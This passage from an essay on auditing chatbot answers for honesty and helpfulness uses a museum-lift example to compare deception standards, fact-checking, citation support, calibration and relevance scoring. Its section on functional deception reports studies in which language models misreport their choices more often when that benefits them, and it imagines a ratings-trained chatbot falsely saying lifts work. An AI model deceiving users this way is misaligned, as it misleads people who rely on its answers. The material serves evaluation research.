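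This helps only if somebody asks. Answer A gives the wheelchair user no reason for suspicion, and a system with detailed information about its users could mislead mainly the trusting ones. Professional testers are better placed than users because they can ask such questions thousands of times before the system is released. I expect this to catch answer A in a familiar setting like a museum, but nobody can list in advance everything that might matter to every user. The objection therefore still applies to any certificate that covers only a system's statements. Stating that limit on the certificate, in words ordinary users understand, would at least help.

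### Likely to mislead a reasonable person

The obvious way to reach answer A is to judge an AI's answer by the impression it gives. American consumer law has judged advertisements this way for decades. The US Federal Trade Commission's policy statement on deception (FTC, 1983) sets out three elements: a representation, omission or practice must be likely to mislead, it must be judged from the perspective of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances, and it must be *material*, which means likely to affect what the consumer does or chooses. The FTC (2016) later restated the test.

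None of the three elements mentions the seller's intention, and the agency doesn't have to show that anyone was actually deceived. An assessor who borrows the test for chatbots has to establish what a reasonable reader would take from an answer, whether that is false, and whether it matters to her decision. (The law itself covers only commerce, so it would not apply to everything a chatbot says.)

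If a practice targets a particular group, such as children or people with a terminal illness, the FTC judges it from the perspective of a reasonable member of that group. Answer A goes to a woman who has said she uses a wheelchair, so her reading is the one that counts. It is enough for a practice to mislead a significant minority of reasonable people, but a company isn't liable for every odd misunderstanding. The policy statement quotes an earlier ruling that the name "Danish pastry" isn't deceptive just because a few people may believe all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

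The test also covers silence. In one case, a dealer sold nearly new used cars at close to list price without telling buyers how previous users had treated the cars. The agency held that buyers would naturally assume nothing in a car's past had seriously reduced its value, so the silence could mislead them. What Answer A leaves out could mislead a reader in the same way.

The FTC treats a seller's omission of a useful fact as deceptive only if the fact was needed to prevent a false impression. Answer B is difficult to judge by this test because readers may understand it differently. A woman who asked about the lift and is told only the opening hours may well notice that half of her question is unanswered, in which case she believes nothing false. Another reader might take "the museum is open on Monday" as a yes to the whole question. The FTC once dismissed a complaint that shoppers in Alaska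 wrongly assumed that unmarked crafts were made by Alaska Natives, because nobody had produced evidence of what shoppers assumed. An auditor should probably ask some readers how they understand answer B before calling it deceptive.

Disclaimers rarely correct a misleading claim. The FTC notes that people may read only a headline and skip the fine print. It held that routine admissions that Listerine could not absolutely prevent colds did not correct the message that it would prevent them. A standing notice under a chat window is at least as easy to ignore as fine print.

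Materiality also separates falsehoods that would affect a user's decisions from those that would not, a distinction the rules about falsehood do not make. If a chatbot gives the wrong year for the museum's founding when it has the correct date, that is a negligent falsehood, just as answer D is, but only answer D would change the wheelchair user's plans.

Intent still matters in parts of the FTC's standard. The FTC presumes that a reading is reasonable if the company meant to convey it, and infers that an implied claim is material if the company intended to make it. The agency can also reach these conclusions through surveys, expert opinion or the text itself. Opinions are a more serious exception, since one ground for acting against an opinion is that the seller doesn't honestly hold it. An auditor can't use that ground against "I think the lift should be fine". But under the policy statement,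 she can still object that the opinion misstates its own basis or that a reader would reasonably take it as a statement of fact.

### The rules developers write

AI companies also write rules for their own systems. OpenAI's rules, called the Model Spec, set default behaviour on honesty and factuality among many other things, and the company tests its models against them (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update of 18 August 2026 clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section headed "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

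Whether outsiders can check such rules depends on how a company words them. A rule against *trying* to mislead concerns the system's aims, so it is harder to check than a rule against *leaving people misled*, which concerns what the reader ends up believing. Suppose the wheelchair user asks which gallery is nearest to the lift, wrongly assuming that the lift is working. A reply that only names the correct gallery would leave her with that false belief. An auditor can record that the reply didn't correct the belief, but can't tell whether the system was trying to mislead her.

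A company's rules may not apply in full to products that others build on its models. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) encouraged, but did not require, outside developers to follow certain principles that OpenAI had set for its own products. An auditor of a museum's chatbot therefore can't assume that the model's maker has settled what counts as a fault.

### Why the choice of penalty matters

Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026), in *Truth and Deception*, give a reason to be cautious about penalising both false statements and misleading ones as heavily as possible. In their mathematical model, the two penalties push a speaker in opposite directions.

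A sender knows something about the state of the world and wants the receiver to form a high estimate of it. The sender might be a job applicant who knows her own ability. Her words are imperfect, because the literal description of her record (grades, degrees, past jobs) may flatter her or undersell her. She chooses a report *r* to maximise

P(r) − (c/2)(r − s − x)² − (e/2)(P(r) − E[θ|s])²

Here *θ* is her true ability, *s* is her private information about it, and *x* is the error in the literal description, so *s + x* is the literally truthful report. *P(r)* is what the employer believes after reading her report. The weight *c* penalises lying, which in this model means departing from the literal description. The weight *e* penalises deception, which means leaving the employer with a belief that differs from what her own information supports. To apply the penalty for deception, an assessor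 would need to know her information but not her intentions.

A heavier penalty for lying makes the applicant exaggerate less, but it also keeps her close to the literal description, including its errors, so the employer learns less about her ability. A heavier penalty for deception makes her correct for those errors, so the report becomes more informative. She also exaggerates more, but by a predictable amount that a rational employer subtracts.

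Simple numbers show the size of the effect. Suppose she knows her ability exactly, and the errors in the literal description vary as much as ability does, with both variances set to 1. Solving the equilibrium equation of Bertomeu and Cheynel then gives these results:

| Penalty for lying (c) | Penalty for deception (e) | Average exaggeration | Uncertainty left to the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 28% |
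| 1 | 4 | 0.81 | 5% |
| 4 | 4 | 0.15 | 28% |

Raising the penalty for deception from 1 to 4 removes most of the employer's uncertainty, but raising the penalty for lying to 4 as well restores all of it. Bertomeu and Cheynel also study an extra penalty for messages that are both untrue and deceptive. Combined with a high penalty for deception, this extra penalty can give the employer nearly full information with little loss to the sender.

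These results describe an idealised conversation. The employer knows what the applicant wants and discounts her report accordingly, but the wheelchair user believes what the chatbot tells her, so even a predictable exaggeration could leave her stranded. The model is more useful as a warning against penalising only literal falsehoods. "There is a lift" is literally true of the building, and a system penalised only for false statements has no incentive to give a more helpful answer.

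### Functional deception

A hoverfly has stripes like a wasp's, so birds avoid it. Biologists call this deception without assuming that the fly intends it. Several AI researchers have borrowed the idea. In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) leave intention out of their definition because researchers haven't settled whether attributing it to language models is useful. Under the definition they adopt, deception occurs when a receiver takes a signal to mean something untrue and acts on it, and the sender benefits.

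Answer D could fit this description. The wheelchair user reads that the lift is working and sets out for the museum, although she can't get upstairs. It is harder to tell whether the chatbot benefits. Taylor and Bergen treat the instructions in the prompt as the system's goals. Answer D serves those goals if the museum has told its chatbot to bring in visitors, but not if it has told it to answer questions accurately. So an assessor needs to know the system's instructions, and perhaps what its training rewarded, as well as the text and the facts.

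*AI Deception*, a large survey by Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), gives a more formal definition of deception with three conditions. The receiver's action must bring the sender an actual or potential gain, it must be a rational response to what the receiver believes, and that belief must differ from what the sender believes. An assessor who can't establish a chatbot's beliefs can't apply the last condition, which is the problem functional definitions were supposed to avoid. Taylor and Bergen do better here by comparing a model's output with a truth in its information state, available from its training data or the conversation.

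A functional definition can cover conduct that the other standards handle badly, such as misleading truths and strategic silence, and a company can't escape it by showing that nobody meant any harm. Critics usually object that it groups errors with schemes. For example, it is hardly deceit when a chatbot invents a reference because it has no real one, even though the answer may please the user and earn a good rating.

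Chen and colleagues answer that deception leaves observable signs. The misleading signal should become more likely as it becomes more useful to the system, and it should recur in similar situations. It should also change what receivers believe and do, which experimenters can test by intervening. An invented reference that happens to please someone once would not meet these criteria. Neither would a booking script that reports a lift for every building that has one, because its report doesn't depend on whether a false impression would benefit the system.

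The experiment by Taylor and Bergen shows how one might look for the first of these signs. They had 18 language models play simple games in which each player chooses one of two options and the model can send the other player a message about its own choice. In the main condition, one player wins at the other's expense, so a false message can help the model win. In the comparison conditions, both players do best by cooperating, or no points are at stake, or the other player has already chosen and the message can't affect the outcome. All the models misreported their choice in at least some conditions, and they generally did so more often when it could benefit them. A model that misreports when nothing is at stake may simply be unreliable, but unreliability doesn't as easily explain why misreports increase when something is at stake.

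This answers only part of the complaint. Suppose developers train a museum's chatbot on visitors' ratings, and it learns to say that lifts are working because people like to hear it. This behaviour could show all three signs even though nobody planned it. Supporters of the functional definition would call it deception, while people who think deception requires a plan would call it a training defect. An auditor can report the pattern without taking a side, as long as she doesn't use the word "deception" in a way that implies a motive she hasn't found.

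The functional standard also misses many cases, because a false answer that benefits nobody isn't functional deception, however much trouble it causes. The wheelchair user is stuck at the foot of the stairs whether or not anyone benefits from the answer, so the rules about negligence and misleading impressions serve her better.

### The museum answers under each standard

The verdicts below apply to a case where the chatbot had the museum's current record, including the notice about the lift, and the person asking had said she uses a wheelchair.

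| Standard | A: open, and there is a lift | B: open | C: open, but lift out of service until the 20th | D: open, and the lift is working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No false statements | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| No negligent falsehoods | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails, because the record contradicted it |
| Nothing likely to mislead a reasonable recipient | Fails, because she will assume she can use the lift | Unclear without evidence of how readers take it | Passes | Fails |
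| No functional deception | Undecided: depends on whether such answers recur when they benefit the system | Undecided, and only if readers form a false belief | Passes | Undecided, for the same reason as A |

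## Testing whether an answer is true, supported and suitably confident

An auditor has to check some facts before she can apply any of these standards, often for thousands of answers. She can test much of what Grice grouped under Quality without knowing what a system believes, by checking whether an answer's claims are true, whether its cited sources support them, and whether it sounds about as confident as it should. She should score these separately, because an answer can do well on one and badly on another.

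### Checking truth claim by claim

Long answers usually mix true and false statements, so calling a whole answer true or false is too crude. Most automatic checkers use a language model to split the answer into separate claims. They retrieve evidence about each claim and label the claim *supported*, *contradicted* or *undecided*. The answer's score is the share of its claims that the evidence supports. Answer D makes two claims, that the museum is open on Monday and that the lift is working. The museum's record supports one and contradicts the other, so D scores 50%.

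An answer's score can change considerably depending on how the auditor treats undecided claims. Suppose an answer makes ten claims, and the evidence supports seven, contradicts one and leaves two undecided. The answer scores 70% if she includes all ten claims and 88% if she leaves out the undecided ones, so she should report how many claims were supported, contradicted and undecided.

FActScore (2023) introduced claim-by-claim scoring of long texts, and SAFE (2024) used web searches to find the evidence. Newer checkers do better but still make many mistakes. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared several checkers by *balanced accuracy*, the average of how often a checker passes sentences that the evidence supports and how often it flags sentences that the evidence doesn't support. Guessing scores 50%. Using OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, SAFE averaged 53.5% and a later method, VeriScore,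 averaged 64.5%. The ElementCheck method had the best average, 70.4%, using a larger model, Qwen3-235B.

ElementCheck avoids splitting sentences where it can. It draws a graph of the things a sentence mentions, with a line between any two that the sentence connects. If the graph is compact, ElementCheck judges the sentence as a whole. If the graph is sprawling or in pieces, it judges each connection separately and runs a new search on any it can't settle. With GPT-4o-mini, ElementCheck averaged only 64.8%, barely ahead of VeriScore, so the choice of model seems to matter a lot.

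The model also affects which mistakes a checker makes. The table shows ElementCheck's results with two models on the largest of the three test collections. The published figures imply that the evidence supported about 80% of the sentences in that collection, and the last column is calculated from that share.

| Model doing the checking | Supported sentences it passes | Unsupported sentences it catches | Supported share it would report |
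|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87% | 56% | 78% |
| GPT-5.1 | 67% | 80% | 58% |

GPT-4o-mini's overall figure is nearly right only because its two kinds of mistake almost cancel out. It misses 44% of the unsupported sentences, while GPT-5.1 catches far more of them but also flags a third of the supported ones. An auditor who wants one number for a whole system might accept GPT-4o-mini. If she wants to find individual errors, such as a sentence that directs someone to a broken lift, she would do better with GPT-5.1 and a person to review what it flags. Newer models may well improve on both.

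Giving a checker more evidence doesn't necessarily help. In one test by Wang and colleagues, a checker caught 16% of the unsupported sentences when it read ten search results, but only 11% when it read twenty. When it started with ten results and could search again for the parts it hadn't settled, it caught 52%.

Splitting an answer into claims introduces errors, though a good program rarely distorts what it extracts. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers read 410 claims that a model extracted from 15 answers. Only one misstated the answer, and 13 made no sense without their context. Omissions are more common. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) studied the AI-written summaries that Google places above its search results. In a sample of 100 summaries, the program extracted 1,379 claims, 24 of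 them faulty, but missed 273 facts. A false statement that the program misses doesn't affect the score.

It is also unclear how to split an answer into claims correctly. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 works relevant to formal methods of fact-checking and found none that formally specifies how to write a claim in checkable form. A program can turn "it is open on Monday" into "the museum is open on Monday", but someone still has to decide whether that means next Monday or every Monday.

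### What splitting loses

Answer A gets a perfect score on this kind of check. A checker splits it into two claims, "the museum is open on Monday" and "there is a lift to the upper floor", and the museum's record supports both. Answer C also gets a perfect score, although only C includes what the wheelchair user needs to know.

Answer A misleads her only as a reply to her question, so a checker that receives the claims one at a time, without the question, cannot detect this.

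Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, give an example that doesn't depend on a question: "John had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up with her." Readers will assume that the fight came first and probably contributed to the decision. If John had already decided before the fight, both halves of the sentence are true but the sentence is misleading. Checking each half separately would miss this, because the misleading implication comes from joining them.

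They suggest a remedy called *claim expansion*. A language model lists the further conclusions people would probably draw from a statement, and the checker tests those too. For answer A, the list should include "a wheelchair user can reach the upper floor on Monday", which the record contradicts.

Chan and colleagues propose this without testing it, and acknowledge that the model may invent inferences that no reader would draw. Their scoring rule is also a problem because it depends on the proportion of inferences the checker can verify. If the model lists nine harmless inferences and the one about Monday, answer A scores 90%. An auditor would do better to ask whether any inference that matters to the reader is false.

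Another approach examines the facts that an answer leaves out. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) studies what is lost when language models discuss news articles. A model receives all the facts from an article, along with the subset that remained after the discussion, and judges whether the subset alone would seriously mislead a reader. A subset that keeps many facts can still mislead if it omits the caveats. Answer A keeps the opening day and the lift but omits the repair notice, so this test might well catch it. The test requires a complete list of the relevant facts, which is easy to get for one museum but hard for most questions.

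### Whether the cited sources support the answer

Many AI answers now include links. An auditor can check whether each link leads to a real page and whether that page contains what the answer attributes to it.

A program can't always tell whether a cited page exists. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) audited the links that four AI search engines gave. According to a survey, *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), the auditors couldn't collect text from 27.1% of the addresses, because the pages were inaccessible, had disappeared or weren't text. The engines didn't necessarily make up those sources, since a video exists even if a program can't read it, so an auditor should count dead links separately from pages that her software can't open. A working link may still lead to a weak source. A detection program classified about 16% of the pages that the auditors retrieved as AI-generated.

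Xu and colleagues carried out one of the largest audits so far of whether cited pages support the claims in AI summaries. They sent Google 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026 and received 7,583 AI summaries. A language model split these into claims and compared 98,020 of them with the text of the cited pages. The pages supported 89% of the claims, though sometimes only in vaguer terms. They didn't mention 7.0%, contradicted 2.7% and disagreed among themselves about 1.4%. One summary described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, although according to its cited sources the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

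The 11% rate of claims without proper support may be too high. The software skipped social media and video sites, and more than half of the unsupported claims came from summaries that cited at least one of these. If the skipped pages supported every such claim, the rate would fall to about 5%. Weather searches had an especially high rate because the forecasts had changed by the time the software read the pages. A museum chatbot's answer about a broken lift would also look unsupported if the museum repaired the lift and updated the notice before the auditor checked it, so she should save the cited pages when she collects the answers.

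A study of health questions found much weaker support. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, put 3,611 questions to Google in September 2026, and nearly all of them produced an AI summary. The cited pages supported 47% of the statements that the researchers could compare with them. Their checking program was stricter than human readers, and correcting for that raised the estimate to 57%, plus or minus 12 percentage points. Of all the statements, 21% were factual claims with no citation. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. The summary advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

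Support rates from different audits are comparable only if the questions, the checker and the counting rule are the same. Here, the health questions were longer and harder, and the two teams used different checking programs. Xu and colleagues also accepted support from any page the summary cited, whereas Agnoli and colleagues set aside statements to which Google had attached no link. The difference between their results therefore doesn't show that Google's summaries became four or five times worse between April and September.

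People can judge citations directly, though it takes much more work. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. They judged that 31% of the answers had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major errors of accuracy. Developers have since replaced the models behind these assistants, so these figures describe the 2025 versions.

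An answer can be well supported and still be false. If the museum's website hasn't been updated since the lift broke, a chatbot can cite the page correctly for the claim that the lift is working, and the wheelchair user still can't get upstairs. Agnoli and colleagues compared support with accuracy in the health summaries, using a model to grade the summaries against criteria written by doctors. They found no measurable relationship between how well the cited pages supported a summary and how accurate it was. Summaries without citations scored about as well as the rest. One possible reason is that the system writes an answer first and then looks for pages to match, in which case the links would show little about the evidence it actually used. A reader can still check the links, but she shouldn't trust an answer more just because it has them.

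### Calibration and the Brier score

A confident statement needs more evidence than a hedged one, so an auditor also has to check how much confidence an answer expresses. When a system attaches probabilities to its answers, she can compare those probabilities with how often the answers are correct.

A system is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a chatbot answers ten questions, states 90% confidence each time and gets seven right. Calibration would require nine correct answers, so the chatbot is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

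The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, measures the error in each stated probability. Subtract 1 from the probability if the answer was right, or 0 if it was wrong, and square the result. The score is the average over all the answers, and lower is better. Here the calculation is:

- Seven right answers: 7 × (0.9 − 1)² = 0.07
- Three wrong answers: 3 × (0.9 − 0)² = 2.43
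- Brier score: (0.07 + 2.43) / 10 = 0.25

If the chatbot had claimed 70% confidence each time, it would have scored 0.21. If it had claimed 50%, it would have scored 0.25, the same as it did by claiming 90%, so its claims of 90% were no more informative than saying it had no idea.

Overstating confidence doesn't pay under this score. If an answer's real chance of being right is *q* and the system states *p*, the expected score is

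(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

This is lowest when *p* equals *q*. The second term depends on how well the system can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If a chatbot claims 70% confidence in each of ten answers and seven are right, it is perfectly calibrated, but its user can't tell which three to doubt. If it claimed 95% for the seven right answers and 10% for the three wrong ones, its score would drop to about 0.005.

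Ten answers are too few to judge a real system. A chatbot that is right 90% of the time would still get seven or fewer right in about 7% of ten-answer tests. A well-calibrated system will also look overconfident if an automatic checker wrongly marks two of its correct answers as false. An auditor should therefore have people verify at least a sample of the truth labels in a calibration test.

Most answers don't contain a probability. An auditor can ask for one afterwards, and Chan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models gave well-calibrated estimates when asked. But the wheelchair user reads only "the lift is working" and goes by how sure it sounds. A system can therefore be well calibrated when an auditor questions it but overconfident in its ordinary answers.

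### Wording that outruns the evidence

Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, proposes a way to measure confidence from wording alone. He argues that language models write with more rhetorical force than their evidence justifies, and he calls this *epistemic-rhetorical miscalibration*. His method counts three kinds of feature:

- *Rhetorical devices*, such as rhetorical questions and groups of three parallel phrases.
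- *Genuine markers* of how far a claim goes and what it rests on, such as "may", "probably" and "according to".
- *Performed hesitancy*, which sounds cautious without identifying any uncertainty. His examples include "It depends on how one defines causation."

Write R, G and P for the number of rhetorical devices, genuine markers and performed-hesitancy markers per sentence. The two main measures are then

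Form-meaning divergence = R × P / (G + 1)

Genuine-to-performed ratio = G / (P + 1)

A third metric uses entropy to measure how evenly the rhetorical devices are spread through a text. Bakhshi expects good writers to save them for the points where the argument needs them.

He applied the measures to 225 argumentative texts. Human experts wrote 75, other people wrote 75, and four language models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) produced the rest. All the human texts date from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

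| Average per text | Experts | Non-experts | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine markers per sentence | 0.283 | 0.182 | 0.242 |
| Performed hesitancy per sentence | 0.057 | 0.058 | 0.114 |
| Form-meaning divergence | 0.009 | 0.012 | 0.017 |
| Genuine-to-performed ratio | 0.267 | 0.172 | 0.217 |
| Evenness of devices (1 = fully even) | 0.666 | 0.697 | 0.753 |

The models performed hesitancy about twice as often as either human group. Compared with the experts, they used almost twice as many groups of three and fewer than half as many rhetorical questions. The four models didn't differ significantly from one another, but the study had only 12 to 31 texts from each and could easily have missed a difference.

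These findings about style are interesting, but the framework has serious problems as a test of whether confidence matches evidence. One problem is that the formula for divergence multiplies by P, so a text without performed hesitancy scores zero however boldly it overclaims. Bakhshi illustrates overclaiming with a sentence that opens "Without question" and lists sweeping harms from lack of sleep. A text made up of such sentences would get a perfect score of zero, as would answer D.

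The "+ 1" in the formulas also distorts the results. Because G is very small in all three groups, dividing by G + 1 hardly changes the result, and the language models' higher divergence mostly reflects their higher P. The experts used genuine markers about five times as often as performed ones but had a genuine-to-performed ratio of only 0.267, even though Bakhshi treats a ratio below 1 as a sign that performed markers predominate.

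A more basic problem is that the method doesn't involve checking evidence. "According to the museum" counts as a genuine marker even if the museum never published the claim, and "certainly" counts even if the evidence is weak. A language model can do all of the annotation, but Bakhshi did not formally test its labels against those of human coders. He acknowledges this limitation and notes that the texts are all English argumentative prose. The models were also instructed to acknowledge a counterargument and engage honestly with uncertainty, which may have changed how often they hedged. Results for short factual replies could be quite different.

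An auditor can still use the distinction between genuine and performed hesitancy. "Accessibility in historic buildings is a complex matter" sounds careful but gives the wheelchair user nothing to act on. "The museum's notice gives the 20th as the end of the repairs, but I can't confirm that date" identifies what is uncertain and where the information comes from. The auditor then has to check the notice, because only the evidence can show whether the hedge was appropriate.

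### An error and a lie get the same score

None of these checks covers Grice's maxim against saying what one believes to be false. Imagine two chatbots that both have the museum's current record and cite it in giving answer D. One has misread the date on the repair notice. The other believes the lift is broken, if chatbots can have beliefs, but says it isn't. In both cases the claim about the lift is false, the cited page contradicts it, and the wording is equally confident. The auditor compares the same text with the same facts, so she has to give both chatbots the same scores.

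The Brier score tests calibration by comparing a system's stated probabilities with what turned out to be true, so it doesn't show whether the system believes them. A chatbot that estimates a 30% chance that a lift is working but tells users 90% will look overconfident over many answers, and so will one that sincerely estimates 90% and is usually wrong. Training a system on the Brier score gives it a reason to state its best estimate, but the score still doesn't show whether it did.

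Some researchers have tried to determine what a system believes by asking it or by checking whether its answers stay consistent. Others have not tried. Miehling and colleagues, for example, omitted honesty from their experiment on conversational maxims.

The difference between an error and a lie matters most to whoever has to fix the chatbot. Better date handling would fix a chatbot that misread the notice, but not one that read it correctly and lied.

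## Testing whether an answer is informative, relevant and clear

A true and well-supported answer can still be useless to the person who asked. Answer B gives only the museum's opening day, and answer E puts the notice about the lift after a long history of the building. Both would pass a check of truth, sources and confidence, but they have faults of Quantity, Relation and Manner. An auditor can judge these faults only once she knows what the answer was for.

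### What the answer is for

How much an answer should say and what counts as relevant depend on the kind of conversation. *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2022) compares three kinds. Scientific discussion aims to explain, predict or control things in the world, so people should keep facts apart from opinions. Democratic debate aims to let people cooperate despite their disagreements, which makes civility important. Storytelling aims to produce original work, which needn't be true. If a player in a text-adventure game asks whether the museum in the story has a working lift, a cooperative reply can invent one.

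Norms also vary within each kind. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that a research paper needs precise language and citations for most of its claims, while a school textbook can simplify and scientists talking informally can exchange hunches. Political satire mixes debate with storytelling and may break the usual rules on purpose.

They suggest that Quantity may mean much the same in every kind of conversation, while Quality varies more. The museum case suggests otherwise. Whether the lift is working doesn't depend on who asks, but the wheelchair user needs to know and a visitor who always takes the stairs doesn't.

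An auditor should write down the purpose, as shown by the question and its setting, before she reads any answers. If she reads answer E first, she may convince herself that the visitor wanted some history. The purpose can also change as people talk, as Grice noted, so a later reply may have to meet a different need from the first.

Some questions have more than one plausible reading. Suppose the wheelchair user writes on Friday the 11th and asks about "next Monday". Some people would mean the 14th and others the 21st, when the lift should be running again. The auditor should list both readings and check whether they need different answers. Here they do, but answer C works for both because it gives the date, so she can work out whether the lift should be running on the day she means. A chatbot doesn't need to ask what she meant if one short sentence covers both readings.

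Asking is better when covering every reading would take too long. If the city has nine museums and the visitor hasn't said which one she means, a reply about all nine would be a nuisance, and a guess could send her to the wrong building. "Which museum do you mean?" takes her a few seconds to answer. But asking whether she meant the public or staff entrance would waste her time, since hardly any visitor means the staff entrance. An auditor should judge a clarifying question by how likely the other readings were and how much trouble a wrong guess would have caused. The auditor shouldn't score it for information, because it would nearly always get zero.

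A chatbot can sometimes help a user who hasn't explained her purpose. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel see potential in what they call "context construction and elucidation", in which the system adds important context that the user didn't ask for. For example, if a visitor asks only whether there is a lift, the chatbot might add that it is out of service until the 20th.

### Counting the needed facts

Once the auditor knows the purpose, she can test Quantity by listing the facts that the reader needs. She then calculates two shares:

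Recall = needed facts in the answer / all needed facts

Precision = needed facts in the answer / all facts in the answer

Low recall means the answer gives too little information, and low precision means it gives too much. The wheelchair user needs three facts: the museum is open on Monday, it has a lift, and the lift is out of service. Suppose answer E contains 40 facts, including these three. The last column combines recall (R) and precision (P) in the usual way, as 2PR / (P + R).

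| Answer | Recall | Precision | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: open, and there is a lift | 2/3 | 2/2 | 0.80 |
| B: open | 1/3 | 1/1 | 0.50 |
| C: open, but lift out of service | 3/3 | 3/3 | 1.00 |
| E: long history, with C at the end | 3/3 | 3/40 | 0.14 |

The combined score puts answer E far below answer A, even though a patient reader of E learns that she can't get upstairs, while a reader of A makes a wasted trip. So an auditor should report recall and precision separately.

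Recall has a similar problem, because it gives every fact the same weight. A reply that says only that the lift is out of service until the 20th supplies two of the three facts, since it implies that there is a lift. It therefore scores 2/3, the same as answer A. But nobody who read this reply would set out expecting to reach the upper floor, whereas A omits the one fact that reverses the user's decision.

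Giving the important fact a larger weight would lower A's score, but a good average over many answers could still hide the failure. It works better for the auditor to fail any answer that leaves out a fact that would change what the reader does, whatever the answer's recall.

The score also depends on how the auditor divides the facts. If she treats "there is a lift, but it is out of service" as a single fact, the list has two entries, and A and B both score 1/2. Recall also doesn't detect falsehood. Answer D also gets 2/3, because "the lift is working" implies that a lift exists, so the auditor has to check whether an answer is true before measuring recall.

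Researchers who evaluate search systems have used lists of this kind for more than twenty years. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs, introduced them in 2003 and called the listed facts *nuggets*. A *vital* nugget must appear in a good answer, while an *okay* nugget is worth having but not essential. Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, automated the procedure with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The model reads passages on the topic, builds a list of up to 30 facts, labels each one vital or okay, and keeps the top 20. It then decides whether an answer supports each fact fully, partly or not at all. The main score is

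Vital nuggets that the answer fully supports / all vital nuggets

Partial support gets no credit. That is sensible in the museum case, where answer A partly supports "the lift exists but is out of service" but omits the important fact that the lift is out of service.

The distinction between vital and okay facts removes trivia from the score, but all three museum facts are vital, so A still gets 2/3. A would score even higher on a related measure. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) divide a long question into sub-questions and count each one as covered if the answer fully supports at least one of its facts. Answer A contains a true fact about the opening day and another about the lift, so it would cover both halves of the question and score 100%.

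A model that compiles the list can also misjudge what people need. Pradeep and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to "prefer nuggets that provide more interesting information", which could lead it to leave out a useful but dull fact, such as a repair notice. On 20 questions for which human assessors wrote their own lists, GPT-4o also labelled 70% of the facts on its lists "vital", while the assessors labelled 59% of theirs vital.

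The assessors needed about two and a half hours per question to write a list from scratch, and about one hour to edit a draft from the model. Whether that time is worthwhile depends on whether the auditor wants to rank whole systems or check individual answers. Pradeep and colleagues compared automatic scores with scores from human assessors who had edited the lists and matched the answers to them. They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.89 for ranking whole systems. For ranking the answers to a single question, it averaged only 0.49, rising to 0.66 when people edited the lists and the model did only the matching. They conclude that the automatic method isn't adequate for debugging individual answers. An auditor looking for a particular bad answer should therefore write the list herself, or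 at least edit the model's draft.

Some of the most useful facts on a list may be ones that nobody asked for. Taken literally, the wheelchair user's question about whether the museum had a lift could be fully answered with "yes". *The Gricean Maxims in NLP* (Krause and Vossen, 2024), a survey of 78 works on language technology, traces the opposing view to database research from 1992, which recommended supplementing the direct answer with extra or alternative information that suited the user's needs.

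### Relevance as ruling out possibilities

Grice's maxim of Relation is only two words long, and he admitted that it concealed problems he found "exceedingly difficult", such as what kinds of relevance there are and how they shift during a conversation. Linguists have since found a more precise way to put part of it, which starts by treating a question as the set of its possible answers. "Is the museum open on Monday, and can I use the lift?" has four:

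1. Open, and the lift is usable.
2. Open, and the lift is not usable.
3. Closed, and the lift is usable.
4. Closed, and the lift is not usable.

A reply is relevant if it rules out at least one of the four possibilities. Answers A and B both rule out 3 and 4. Answer C also rules out 1, which leaves only the true one. The building's history rules out none of them. *Neural Conversation Models and How to Rein Them in* (Galetzka, Beyer and Schlangen, 2023) gives an example in which someone asks when *Pulp Fiction* came out and the system replies that Uma Thurman is a very popular actress. She is in the film, so the reply is on topic, but it doesn't rule out any release date.

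This test excludes some helpful replies if it is applied strictly. "The museum's website mentions repairs this month" rules nothing out, but it makes it less likely that the lift is usable. An auditor can account for such replies by asking whether a reply should change how likely the reader thinks each possibility is. The auditor should also consider the reader's purpose, as well as the reader's words, when listing the possibilities. A warning about steps at the front door rules out none of the four answers above, but it matters a great deal to someone in a wheelchair.

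The *Rational Speech Act* model turns this idea into a score. The psychologists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced it in 2012 to explain how people choose and interpret words. The value of an utterance *u* when the true state of the world is *s* is

log₂ L₀(s | u) − cost(u)

L₀ is a *literal listener*, who believes exactly what the words state. L₀(s | u) is the probability this listener assigns to the true state after hearing the utterance. The first term is in bits because the logarithm has base 2. It is zero if the listener becomes certain of the truth, and it falls by 1 each time her probability for the truth halves. The cost term represents the effort of producing or reading the words.

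Suppose that the four states are equally likely before the chatbot answers. State 2 is the true one.

| Answer | States left open | Probability of the true state | Score before cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: open, and there is a lift | 1 and 2 | 1/2 | −1 bit |
| B: open | 1 and 2 | 1/2 | −1 bit |
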